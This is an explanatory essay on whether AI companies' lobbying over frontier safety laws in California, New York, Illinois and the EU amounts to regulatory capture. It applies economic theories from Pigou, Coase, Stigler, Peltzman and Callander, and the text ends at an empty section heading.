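# Lobbying and regulatory capture in AI safety regulation, and the limits of public-choice explanations

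## The economic ideas behind the dispute

Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have begun to write safety rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The rules deal with severe accidents and misuse, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or carries out a cyberattack on its own. The companies lobby over these rules and have money at stake, but they also know more about the models than almost anyone in government, so lawmakers can't simply ignore them. Economists have argued about similar situations in other industries for about a century, and their argument bears on what an observer should infer when an AI company supports or opposes a safety rule.

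Two bills show that AI companies don't always oppose safety regulation. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of large models to send safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to switch off models under their control. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Less than two years later, Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires the largest developers to hire outside auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, the Daily Herald reported.

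OpenAI's opposition to the California bill and its support for the Illinois bill fit both a cynical and a charitable explanation. It may have fought the first to save money and backed the second to burden smaller rivals or head off something worse. Or it may have thought liability was a bad tool and auditing a good one. If a theory fits whatever a company does, the company's behaviour isn't evidence for the theory. A company's position is evidence of its motives only when different motives would have led to different positions. Supporting a rule that requires what a company already does costs it little, so that support is weak evidence of its motives. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the law that California passed a year after SB 1047 failed, contains a legislative finding that the major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Support for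 a rule that costs a company more than it costs its competitors would be much harder to attribute to profit.

### Costs that fall on outsiders

The economic case for safety rules starts from the idea of an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the decision that causes it. Suppose a criminal pays for access to an AI model and uses it to break into a hospital's computer network, and the hospital has to turn ambulances away for a week. The hospital neither bought the model nor had a say in the developer's precautions. Now suppose (the numbers are invented) that the developer could have spent $10 million on safeguards that would have cut hospitals' expected losses by $50 million and its own, from lawsuits and departing customers, by $2 million. Society would gain $42 million from the safeguards, but the developer would lose $8 million, so it has a financial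 reason to skip them even if no one there is malicious.

Externalities can also be benefits. A model might help a laboratory find a drug whose value goes mostly to patients, and lawmakers who worry that safety rules will slow innovation are often thinking of such gains.

The English economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that government use taxes and subsidies to correct this kind of calculation. Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021), in *Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem*, quote his claim that for each harmful industry there is "one rate of tax, which would have the optimum effect". Economists now use the term Pigovian tax for a charge on an activity equal to the harm it imposes on others. If the developer owed an extra $50 million whenever it went without the safeguards, it would install them. Officials would not need to know which safeguards work best, but they would need to know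 the size of the harm, which is hard to estimate for a kind of attack that has rarely or never happened.

The British economist Ronald Coase replied in 1960 that harm runs in both directions, since protecting a farmer's crops from a neighbour's cattle hurts the neighbour. If the neighbour is liable for trampled crops, she stops adding steers at the point where one more would do as much damage as it earns. If she isn't liable, the farmer can pay her to keep fewer, and the herd ends up the same size. A Coasian bargain is a private agreement like this, in which those who cause a harm and those who suffer it settle how much of it there will be. It depends on low transaction costs, meaning the costs of finding the other parties, negotiating with them and enforcing the agreement. These would be enormous for the hospital, because neither it nor the thousands of other possible victims can know in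 advance whose model an attacker will use. Coase would probably have agreed, as Deryugina and colleagues note that he didn't seem to think the conditions for costless bargaining were likely to hold in most situations.

### The government as an interested party

Both answers give the government an important job. Public choice studies politics on the assumption that voters, officials and firms pursue their own interests there as they do in markets. The American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock were among its main founders in the 1960s. They complained that much earlier economics described how markets fail and then handed the problem to a government assumed to have no interests of its own.

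Setting the Pigovian tax on the hospital attack requires an estimate of the $50 million harm, and the developer holds most of the relevant information and has a strong incentive to give a low figure. The legislators who set the rate want to be re-elected, and some of them want donations. The agency that collects the tax may want a larger budget, and each exemption benefits the firm that gets it. The resulting tax could be too low or too high, because nothing in the process reliably brings it close to the true harm.

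Coasian bargaining has the same difficulty, because somebody must first decide who holds the right. In Coase's ideal case, where a rancher's cattle damage a neighbour's crops, the herd is the same size whoever holds the right, but the assignment determines who pays whom. Similarly, developers pay hospitals if they are liable, but if they aren't, hospitals must pay them for extra care or go without it. A developer therefore has good reason to spend heavily on securing the right, even where economists think the assignment doesn't affect efficiency. A review of environmental disputes by Deryugina and colleagues found that disagreement over whether the polluter had a right to pollute was a major reason why parties ended up in court when they might have struck a deal.

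Public choice doesn't establish that governments should leave the developer unregulated. A decision to have no rule is also a political decision, and those who benefit from it may have lobbied for it. Public choice also assumes that safety campaigners and regulators are self-interested, just as companies are. Coase came close to the public-choice position in his Nobel lecture, where he said that one learns whether government action works better than private negotiation "not by studying imaginary governments but what real governments actually do".

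### Rents, and who organises to get them

In economics, a rent is income above what it would take to keep a person or firm doing what they do now. If a government allows only one company to import tyres, that company can charge more than it could with competitors, and the extra income is a rent. Rent-seeking is spending resources to gain income through political favour instead of production. An AI developer that hires lobbyists to get a rival's model banned is rent-seeking, while one that earns a fortune by building a better model is not.

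Tullock's 1967 article on tariffs, monopolies and theft explained how competition for government favours wastes resources. Economists had treated the extra money that consumers pay to a monopolist as a transfer, which left society no poorer except for the sales that no longer happened. Tullock compared this to theft. A burglary also transfers wealth, but burglars spend time and tools on it and householders buy locks, and those resources could have produced something. In the same way, five firms competing for a licence worth $100 million may together spend close to that amount trying to get it. Anne Krueger named this activity "rent-seeking" in 1974 and estimated that the rents from import licences in Turkey in 1968 were about 15 percent of national output. Her figure measures the value of the rents, and how much of that value firms use up in pursuing them depends on how fierce the competition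 is.

Not all lobbying is rent-seeking. A firm that spends $1 million to stop a rule that would cost it $20 million and protect nobody is defending itself against waste. Another firm may lobby so that it can keep pushing costs onto hospitals. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the rule would have done, which lobbying records alone don't show.

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why some interests reach lawmakers more easily than others. If a safety rule would cost five developers $200 million each and save 300 million people $10 each, its benefits would total $3 billion and its costs $1 billion. Any one developer would still spend $5 million on a campaign that had a fair chance of defeating the rule. Hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to defend it for $10, particularly since people who did nothing would get the $10 too. Olson argues that a member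 of a group will pay for a common good alone if the member's own share of the gain exceeds the whole cost. This is often true in small groups with large stakes, but almost never in large groups with small stakes, which need to offer members something extra for joining or find someone willing to pay on their behalf.

The early numbers on AI lobbying look as Olson would have predicted. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 conference paper by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, cites figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States grew by 120 percent in 2023 and that industry had hired 85 percent of them. These figures measure effort and provide little evidence about results. Olson's logic also applies inside the industry. A weak rule benefits every developer, including those that didn't help lobby for it, so each has some reason to let the others pay. The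 public can also vote, which takes much less effort than lobbying. In November 2026 more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The poll combined AI with data centres, so it doesn't measure concern about catastrophes. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a public with small individual stakes will always stay silent.

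### What counts as capture

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. The outcome can be the content of a rule, the way officials enforce it, or the way lawmakers set up the regulator. The influence can come through meetings and donations, through the information officials receive, or through the friendships and assumptions they share with people in the industry.

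Regulatory capture can produce rules that are too strict or too weak. Most commentators on AI use "capture" for the process that the economist George Stigler described in 1971, in which established firms obtain strict rules that keep competitors out. This is entry-barrier capture. Later literature adds corrosive capture, in which firms obtain rules weaker than the public interest requires, or no rules. An observer who considers only entry-barrier capture will be suspicious of companies that support regulation and will tend to overlook those that oppose it.

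Influence alone isn't enough to show regulatory capture. Suppose SB 315 passed the Illinois legislature because OpenAI and Anthropic backed it. If the audits make accidents less likely at a reasonable cost, industry helped produce a good law, which isn't capture. The first condition for capture might be met if the audits turn out to be a formality, or a burden that only very large companies can bear. It is too early to know, because the audit requirement doesn't begin until 2028.

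A bad rule doesn't by itself prove regulatory capture either. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by cost and scale, although smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that it could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". If he had signed the bill and his criticism was correct, California would have had a defective law, but one that Google, Meta and OpenAI had fought. The defect would have been the drafters' mistake, and calling it capture would require showing that Anthropic, the one developer reported to be on the other side, had caused it.

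The veto is a harder case. It gave three large developers the result they had asked for, but that alone satisfies neither condition. One of Newsom's stated reasons was that the bill selected models by the amount of computation used in training, yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, does the same. That objection therefore can't fully explain the veto. Something else must have made SB 53 more acceptable to him, and the obvious candidate is its lighter duties. This is consistent with successful lobbying, but also with a governor who wanted a more modest law for his own reasons. A critic who alleges capture would still have to show that the delay left the public worse off.

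The first condition is hard to apply because people disagree about what the public interest is. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Someone who cares most about preventing catastrophes and someone who cares most about competition can agree on every fact about a law and still disagree about whether it is an instance of capture.

### The laws in question

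California's SB 53 grew out of the failure of SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts that after vetoing that earlier bill, Governor Newsom convened a working group to design a framework for regulating the largest models. New York and Illinois then passed similar laws. All three states apply their rules to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

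The laws differ more in their deadlines and penalties. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours and caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Illinois has the same deadline and maximum penalties as New York, and also requires an annual audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

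These laws do not amount to a Pigovian tax. For the smallest company in the top category, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. California's penalty applies to violations such as missing reports, false statements and breaches of the company's own safety framework, and its cap stays the same however much damage a model does. The laws also cover a narrow range of harms. AGORA's text of SB 53 limits "catastrophic risk" to incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The hospital attack imagined earlier would probably not qualify, because a criminal directs each step.

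Federal law could still displace, or preempt, the state laws. By late November 2026, the main attempts were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A pending bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that one of the bill's two sponsors is rewriting it to override only state laws less stringent than the federal one.

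The European Union's AI Act is much broader, covering many kinds of AI system. Its rules for general-purpose models are the ones that concern frontier developers.

| Measure | What it requires | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety plans, the ability to shut models down, liability for harm and a new state board | Vetoed on 29 September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, transparency reports for new models, incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
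| New York RAISE Act | Registration, published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration portal open since November 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, an annual independent audit | Signed on 6 July 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Documentation for general-purpose models; risk assessment, incident reporting and security for the most capable | In force since August 2024; duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 |

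## The view that safety rules protect the leading developers

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a paper on law and new technology, argues that the companies calling for technology regulation often help to write it, and end up with rules that keep competitors out. Applied to AI safety, the argument is roughly that much of the cost of complying with a safety law is the same for a developer with ten thousand customers as for one with a hundred million, so the law burdens small companies most. Lawmakers face worried voters who want something done, but can't judge the technical details alone, so they turn to the companies that know most, which are usually the large ones. On this view, a large developer can support strict rules, look responsible and face fewer competitors afterwards.

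This is an accusation of entry-barrier capture, and it draws on about fifty years of work in economics.

### What Stigler argued

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), claimed that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He knew of exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but thought them rare. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. The phrase suggests a regulator that first serves the public and later changes sides, whereas Stigler thought the industry had usually wanted the regulator from the start.

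Stigler's argument starts from the government's power to compel people to do things, which even the richest company lacks. He listed four ways an industry might use that power. An industry can ask the government for cash or ask it to keep new firms out. It can seek help against substitutes and for complements, as butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread. It can also ask officials to fix prices, since firms that try to do so privately tend to undercut each other.

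A cash subsidy attracts new firms that want a share of it. Stigler used this to explain American quotas on imported oil. By his figures, the quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, although the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. The refiners preferred quotas because they would have had to share cash with every new refinery. He therefore proposed that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. When he wrote, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not admitted a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and the number of licensed trucking companies was falling despite more than 5,000 applications a year. By the same reasoning, a leading AI developer should prefer a licence that new laboratories struggle to obtain over a research subsidy that they could also claim.

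Stigler then asked why politicians would agree to this when most voters lose by it. A traveller can choose trains over planes on every trip, but a voter gets one vote every few years, covering hundreds of issues, and has little reason to study any of them. The industries do have a reason, and if a politician turns down ten large ones, all ten will work to elect someone more accommodating. She can't stay in office on the votes of the people who oppose oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary shipyards. In return for what it wants, an industry offers the votes and resources a party needs. The resources may be donations, an executive's time as a fund-raiser, or jobs for party workers. Stigler thus added an account of what politicians gain to Olson's explanation of which groups manage to organise.

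One of Stigler's tests, especially relevant to safety rules, compared the weight limits that every American state set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits had a public purpose, since heavy trucks damage roads, but railways also wanted them because trucks were taking their short-distance freight. Stigler found looser limits where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks, where many farmers owned trucks, and where more of the roads had good surfaces. Together, these factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana favored railways more openly, allowing a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

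His other test was weaker. He expected states to license an occupation earlier if it was large and concentrated in cities, but more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he conceded that the results were "not robust". A ProMarket essay written fifty years after the article lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. That criticism seems fair. The truck limits are good evidence that a competitor's interests can shape a rule with a real public purpose, but they don't establish that industries acquire regulation "as a rule".

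### Why no industry gets everything

Stigler himself noticed that small firms fare better in politics than in markets. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8 percent. Small refiners had little effect on the price of petrol, but they had votes and sympathetic legislators. If the same holds in AI, small developers should be able to win exemptions, and large developers would then gain much less from safety rules.

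Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague at Chicago, turned this kind of limit into a general theory in 1976. In his model, the regulator wants political support and can get it from an industry by letting profits rise or from customers by keeping prices down. Formally, the regulator maximises support M(p, π), which falls with the price p and rises with the industry's profit π.

Suppose a service costs $20 to provide, and the industry would earn the most by charging $60, selling 40 million subscriptions for a profit of $1.6 billion. If the regulator caps the price at $58, the industry sells 42 million and makes $1.596 billion. It loses only $4 million, while its existing customers save $80 million. A regulator who wants votes will choose the lower price, because profits barely change near the price that maximises them. If the price were $20, profits would be zero, and a $2 increase would earn a few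 firms $156 million while adding too little to each customer's bill for most to notice. The regulator will usually set a price between $20 and $60.

Peltzman's theory implies that a law serving only the leading AI developers would be a poor choice even for a cynical legislator, because she could win more support by including something that voters or smaller firms want. This implication also makes the theory harder to refute, since it predicts a law with something for everybody, and an honest compromise could produce the same law.

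### How a costly rule can be profitable

A safety law can hurt competitors by raising their costs, even if it gives no agency the power the Civil Aeronautics Board had to keep airlines out. Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in 1983 that a firm can profit from something that raises its own costs if it raises its competitors' costs by more. Competitors then sell less or charge more, which lets the firm raise its own price, and it profits if that price rises by more than its average cost does. This can be profitable immediately, even if no competitor goes out of business, whereas a firm that tries to ruin competitors by selling below cost has to lose money first and hope to recover it later.

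Suppose that a safety law makes every developer, whatever its size, spend $20 million a year on testing, documentation and audits. That is 0.05 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $40 billion and 20 percent for one with revenue of $100 million. The law burdens the small company more, but the large company still spends $20 million a year, and it gains overall only if weaker competition raises its annual profit by more than that.

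Suppose the small company closes and the large one keeps half of any additional revenue as profit. If the large company wins all $100 million of the small company's business, it makes an extra $50 million and is $30 million better off. If it wins only a quarter, because other large developers take the rest, it makes an extra $12.5 million and is $7.5 million worse off. If the small company instead pays the $20 million and carries on, the large one probably gains nothing. A fixed annual cost doesn't make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so the small company has little reason to raise its prices.

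The larger firm therefore profits from a fixed cost mainly when the cost makes competitors close, stay small or never start. Deterring new competitors may matter most. A new rival that took 1 percent of the large company's revenue would reduce its sales by $400 million and its profit by $200 million, ten times the cost of compliance. This effect is also the hardest part of the argument to check, because nobody can observe a company that was never founded.

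Now suppose the law exempts developers with revenue below $500 million, as the state laws exempt them from their heavier duties. The small company pays nothing and stays in business. The large company still pays $20 million and gets nothing in return, so it would have been better off with no law.

The exemption removes the leading developers' advantage only over competitors below the revenue threshold. A developer with $1 billion in revenue would still pay 2 percent of it. One that grew from $490 million to $510 million would go from owing nothing to owing $20 million, which might persuade it to stop growing or to sell itself to a larger company. Comparing the cost with revenue can also exaggerate the burden. A startup trying to train a frontier model might have almost no sales but $2 billion from investors, and $20 million is 1 percent of that.

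### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company that asked for a law because it would hurt competitors would win little support, so it benefits from allies with better reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle described this in a 1983 article in the magazine *Regulation*, according to Ballotpedia's *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups didn't have to cooperate. The Baptists gave politicians a reason for the ban that they could repeat in public, which the bootleggers couldn't do.

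Yandle applied the theory to AI in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. In this version, one company can be both the Baptist and the bootlegger. His example was OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who in 2023 called for a government agency to license powerful AI systems. Yandle allowed that Altman might be acting altruistically ("who can know?"), but he thought OpenAI could gain from helping to set the standards that everyone else would have to meet.

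Yandle also worried that AI regulation could weaken competition regardless of compliance costs, because developers would learn what their competitors were building. He expected regulation to consist of continual meetings between officials, developers and interest groups, including "sandboxes" in which companies try out new products under supervision. He thought even traditional regulation would be better in this respect, since companies would at least make their own decisions within fixed limits. His essay doesn't identify an AI product that such meetings have delayed or suppressed. Some exchange of information is also hard to avoid if one developer discovers a dangerous flaw that others share. But if he is right, exempting small firms would not solve the problem, because the large ones could stop competing with each other.

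The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes the coalition argument without accusing safety advocates of bad faith. It considers many of them "undoubtedly sincere" and thinks their sincerity helps make the coalition effective. Their warnings about AI risks make strict rules respectable to lawmakers, and large developers can then influence the details. A developer might, for example, help define the legal categories so that most of the cost falls on other firms. Large companies have already paid to set up lobbying operations, while the founders of future companies have no lobbyists to represent them.

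R Street also explains why developers would want protection now. Five or six companies have taken turns at the technological frontier, with about ten more close behind, and R Street estimates that quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen roughly 80 percent since 2023. Leading developers in such a market have a lot to gain from anything that slows their competitors. This is evidence of a motive, but R Street doesn't point to a particular law whose text a developer shaped to burden a competitor.

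It also attributes to developers the motive of heading off harsher regulation by taking part early. A developer that wants to burden its competitors would ask for strict rules, while one that fears strict rules would ask for mild ones.

R Street concludes that when industry and safety advocates form such a coalition, the result is the same as if industry had lobbied alone. That may be true of the rule's effect on competitors, but if the advocates are right about the danger, the rule would also prevent accidents.

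In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, meaning that powerful organisations use regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. *Law Proofing the Future* cites him for three features that make the industry vulnerable. The technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few companies control most of the resources. These features would make capture easier because an agency that is always catching up has to rely on the companies for information and can't easily tell when they are misleading it, and a handful of rich firms can organise without much trouble.

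According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the article, Metcalf expects harms that include entrenched incumbents, weaker competition and unjust barriers that hurt both small developers and the public. His stated aim is to urge caution, and he reviews several proposals for reducing the risk. He doesn't conclude that governments should leave AI alone. One difficulty is that his three features would help a developer get any rule it wanted. A company that can mislead a regulator about the need for an audit could do so to avoid the audit or to impose it on others. The features make influence likely, but whether developers use it to get strict rules depends on whether those rules are profitable for them, as they are in the $20 million example.

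### What the theory predicts

If safety rules mainly protect the leading developers, an observer should be able to find four things.

1. The leading developers ask for strict rules that go beyond what they already do.
2. Small developers, and the investors who fund them, oppose the same rules. This is weak evidence on its own, as companies also dislike useful rules that cost them money. If small developers supported a strict rule that applied to them, however, the theory would be in trouble.
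3. The rules that lawmakers enact apply to new and growing competitors. An exemption that covers nearly all of them would count against the theory, even if the leading developers had supported the law.
4. The market becomes more concentrated after the rules take effect than it would have been without them. Concentration could also rise because chips are expensive or because one company builds a much better model, so the timing alone wouldn't settle the matter.

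Some people who worry about capture would reject the first prediction. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator on public-choice grounds, says that large technology companies have often exploited existing regulation instead of asking for new barriers. If so, a developer could oppose a bill, fail to stop it, and later use the law to its advantage. The second and fourth predictions would then matter more than what the developer had said about the bill.

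The third prediction has a different problem. In both Stigler's and Peltzman's theories, politicians have a motive to look after small firms, so an economist in their tradition could explain an exemption for those firms as easily as its absence. But if small firms are strong enough to win exemptions, she can't also say that large firms control the law.

### Rules that help incumbents and reduce harm

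Even if all four predictions came true, the rules might still be worth having. Few people would want to abolish drug testing just because it favors large drug companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two of Peltzman's examples of rules that may do good overall but also weaken competition. The US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large companies can afford much more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their costs led many small banks to leave the market.

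The same can happen in AI. Suppose a safety law costs five large developers $20 million a year each and forces a startup to close, and customers pay $50 million more as a result. If the law reduces the expected harm from accidents and attacks by $300 million, the public is at least $150 million better off, even if some of the large developers profit. If it reduces that harm by only $100 million, the public could be as much as $50 million worse off. The effect on competition is the same in both cases, but the benefit depends on how dangerous the models are and how well the law works, and the theory of raising rivals' costs doesn't estimate either.

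A rule can also benefit companies without anyone losing. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, built a mathematical model of two companies, one that develops a base model and one that adapts it for a particular use. A badly designed minimum standard could make the product less safe, because the base developer would cut its safety spending and rely on what the law required of the other company. Better-designed rules could improve safety and leave both companies better off. The model covers a supplier and its customer, so it doesn't show how a rule would affect an incumbent and its competitor. It does show that a rule may be good even if a company supports it for profit.

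A defender of the capture view could accept all of this and still object to the particular law. Lawmakers could have exempted the startup in the example or paid for its audit. If either measure would have kept the startup in the market with nearly the same safety for the public, then losing it was avoidable, and the large developers may have lobbied against such measures. This is a better argument than the observation that large companies can afford to comply, because it compares the law with an alternative.

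Whether an exemption is the better alternative depends on how dangerous the startup's models are. If they are too weak to do serious damage, exempting the startup reduces safety little and removes much of what the incumbents would gain from the rules. But if a company with $100 million in revenue can build a model as dangerous as those of a company with $40 billion, exempting the smaller company protects competition but leaves the public exposed to that danger.

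## The view that industry influence leaves rules weak, late or absent

A developer can also profit when a safety rule is too weak or missing, because it saves the cost of safeguards while outsiders bear most of the harm. When industry influence weakens or prevents the rule, the result is called corrosive capture.

The idea is older than AI. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that supervised railroads. He wrote that the commission satisfied "the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads" although its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars have made too much of this letter, which shows what one interested lawyer expected of the commission, not what it later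 did. But the letter does explain why an industry might prefer a weak regulator to none, since voters who believe that someone is supervising the railroads may stop asking for supervision.

### How the predictions change

The two theories of capture differ over which rules are profitable, and so their predictions are nearly opposite.

| | Entry-barrier capture | Corrosive capture |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Ask for strict rules | Oppose strict rules, or support mild ones to avoid them |
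| Small developers and their investors | Oppose the leaders | Side with the leaders |
| Rules that lawmakers enact | Cover new and growing competitors | Are narrow, late, lightly enforced or missing |
| Result | A more concentrated market | More accidents and misuse than a better rule would allow |

The behaviour of small developers especially helps distinguish the theories. If small developers and their investors join the leading developers in fighting a bill, the leaders are probably not using it to shut out smaller rivals.

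Exemptions are harder to interpret, because one that spares small competitors might be a sensible limit or a loophole that industry asked for. An expert at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act by pushing for a broad open-source exemption and a higher computation threshold for classifying models as advanced. A higher threshold would spare some large developers as well as small ones.

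Some laws could involve both kinds of capture, by asking too little of the leading companies while being expensive for their competitors. A former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their existing practices written into law. They would then avoid further spending on safety, while competitors would have to spend money to catch up. California's SB 53 wrote existing practice into law, but it exempts smaller companies from its heavier duties.

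### What a weak rule costs the public

People who fear entry-barrier capture often recommend fewer rules. Under corrosive capture, that advice can make things worse, depending on how much good the weakened rule still does.

Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, in which special interests reduce the benefits of a regulation but leave the public better off than with none, from strong capture, in which the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it entirely. Suppose a testing rule would cost developers $100 million a year and prevent $400 million of harm. Lobbyists persuade lawmakers to require written reports instead, which cost $20 million and prevent $60 million of harm. The public's net gain falls from $300 million to $40 million. This is weak capture, because repealing the rule would lose the remaining $40 million. If the reports prevented only $10 million of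 harm, the public would have a net loss of $10 million a year and the capture would be strong. Repeal would then save $10 million, but replacing the reports with the original tests would leave the public $310 million better off.

In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter write that most regulatory systems, and perhaps all, are weakly captured, but they suspect strong capture is far less common. They base this mainly on case studies of older American agencies, such as the Food and Drug Administration, so their view is only a starting assumption for AI.

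In a supply-chain model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak rule can even reduce safety if it applies only to the companies that adapt a general-purpose model to a particular use. Three experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that companies had pushed for roughly this division, with rules for individual uses of AI instead of for general-purpose models. The companies may have had good reasons, because medical and marketing uses pose different risks. But if Laufer and colleagues are right, lawmakers who accept the division need to set a demanding standard for each use, or they may get less safety than with no law.

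### A race between learning and political power

Corrosive capture requires an industry strong enough to weaken a rule, but frontier developers are young companies. In *Regulating AI* (2025), Steven Callander, a professor at Stanford's business school, explains how a new industry gains that strength. He describes a race in which policymakers try to learn how to regulate a technology before the industry is powerful enough to stop them.

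Nobody yet knows what the right rule for AI is, so a government can't impose it while the industry is still small, as it could with a familiar technology. Callander assumes that people learn about most of a technology's effects on society only by using it, so policymakers learn as the industry grows. The industry also gains political power as it grows, so lawmakers may no longer be able to impose the right rule by the time they know what it is.

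As a hypothetical example, suppose that lawmakers will know which rule is right once 100 million people use a technology, but that the industry will be able to block the rule once 60 million do. The industry will then be able to block the rule before lawmakers know to propose it. If the technology spreads half as fast, both points take twice as long to reach, but the industry still reaches its point first. Slowing adoption helps only if people can learn something in the meantime without it, for instance through laboratory tests. Otherwise, lawmakers must learn more from each user or keep the industry from gaining so much power with each one. Although the incident reports that the state laws require don't prevent the accidents they describe, they might help lawmakers learn more from each user.

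Callander names four sources of an industry's political power: the number of votes from people who work in it or in connected businesses, the location of those votes, a message that the public finds sympathetic, and money. Location matters because many electoral systems give votes more weight in some places than in others. A frontier developer can become very rich with a small workforce, so it would need votes from its customers and suppliers. As a warning, Callander cites the cryptocurrency industry, whose largest firms used their enormous market value to make it the biggest political contributor in the 2024 US elections.

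The theory doesn't imply that every late rule results from capture. Callander builds on work by the economist Joshua Gans, who found conditions under which a government should let an industry grow despite the risks, or even speed up its growth, because the government then learns sooner. A legislature may therefore have good reason to wait. To show corrosive capture, a critic would need evidence that lawmakers already knew enough to act and that industry influence stopped them.

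Companies can also use this political power against competitors. The first companies in a market are usually the first to build political connections, and if a later company threatens them with a different technical approach, they can lobby for standards that favour their own. Later companies foresee this and copy the established approach, so nobody explores the alternatives. Callander regards this as worse than ordinary technological lock-in because lobbying for a standard doesn't improve the product. In ordinary lock-in, an early design survives because engineers have had more practice with it, and that practice makes the product better. A safety test written for today's language models might disadvantage a company with a very different design in this way. However, Callander doesn't give an example from AI, and this part of his argument is closer to entry-barrier capture than to corrosive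 capture.

### Two ways to slow the industry down

Callander's first remedy is to keep market power from turning into political power. Congress could hand AI regulation to an independent agency, which companies would find harder to pressure than a legislature. Congress can overrule an agency but usually needs 60 Senate votes to do so, which protects the agency from sudden political attacks. Callander admits that the industry might capture the agency. He thinks a new agency devoted to AI would be less vulnerable, and he asks readers to imagine how finance would look if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the malpractice of the 2000s.

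A cheaper option would be to give one existing agency clear authority over AI. When several agencies have overlapping powers, a company can seek out the one most favorable to it, and it has even more choice if it can also ask Congress to preempt state rules. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether lawyers, economists or engineers should run the agency.

Timing is a serious difficulty for this remedy because Congress must create the agency early, while lawmakers still know little, and the industry can lobby against the bill. The 60-vote requirement that would protect the agency once it exists also makes it easier for opponents to block it in the first place.

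The second remedy is to shape the industry so that no company acquires all the ingredients of political power. Callander thinks a general limit on market power would destroy too much innovation, so he suggests separating the parts of the industry that have the most money from the parts that have many jobs and a popular message. In the best case, these companies would lobby against each other, and lawmakers would learn from each what the others had left out.

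Separate companies can still lobby together. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI, and two European experts told them that large companies may have more control over what the associations say. Callander himself found, in work with Hongyi Li, that competition makes it harder for a policymaker to get companies to reveal what they know about a technology's harms. Splitting up the industry might therefore give lawmakers more rival lobbyists but make each less candid. His chapter leaves open whether policymakers can make either remedy work.

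### What people close to the policy process reported

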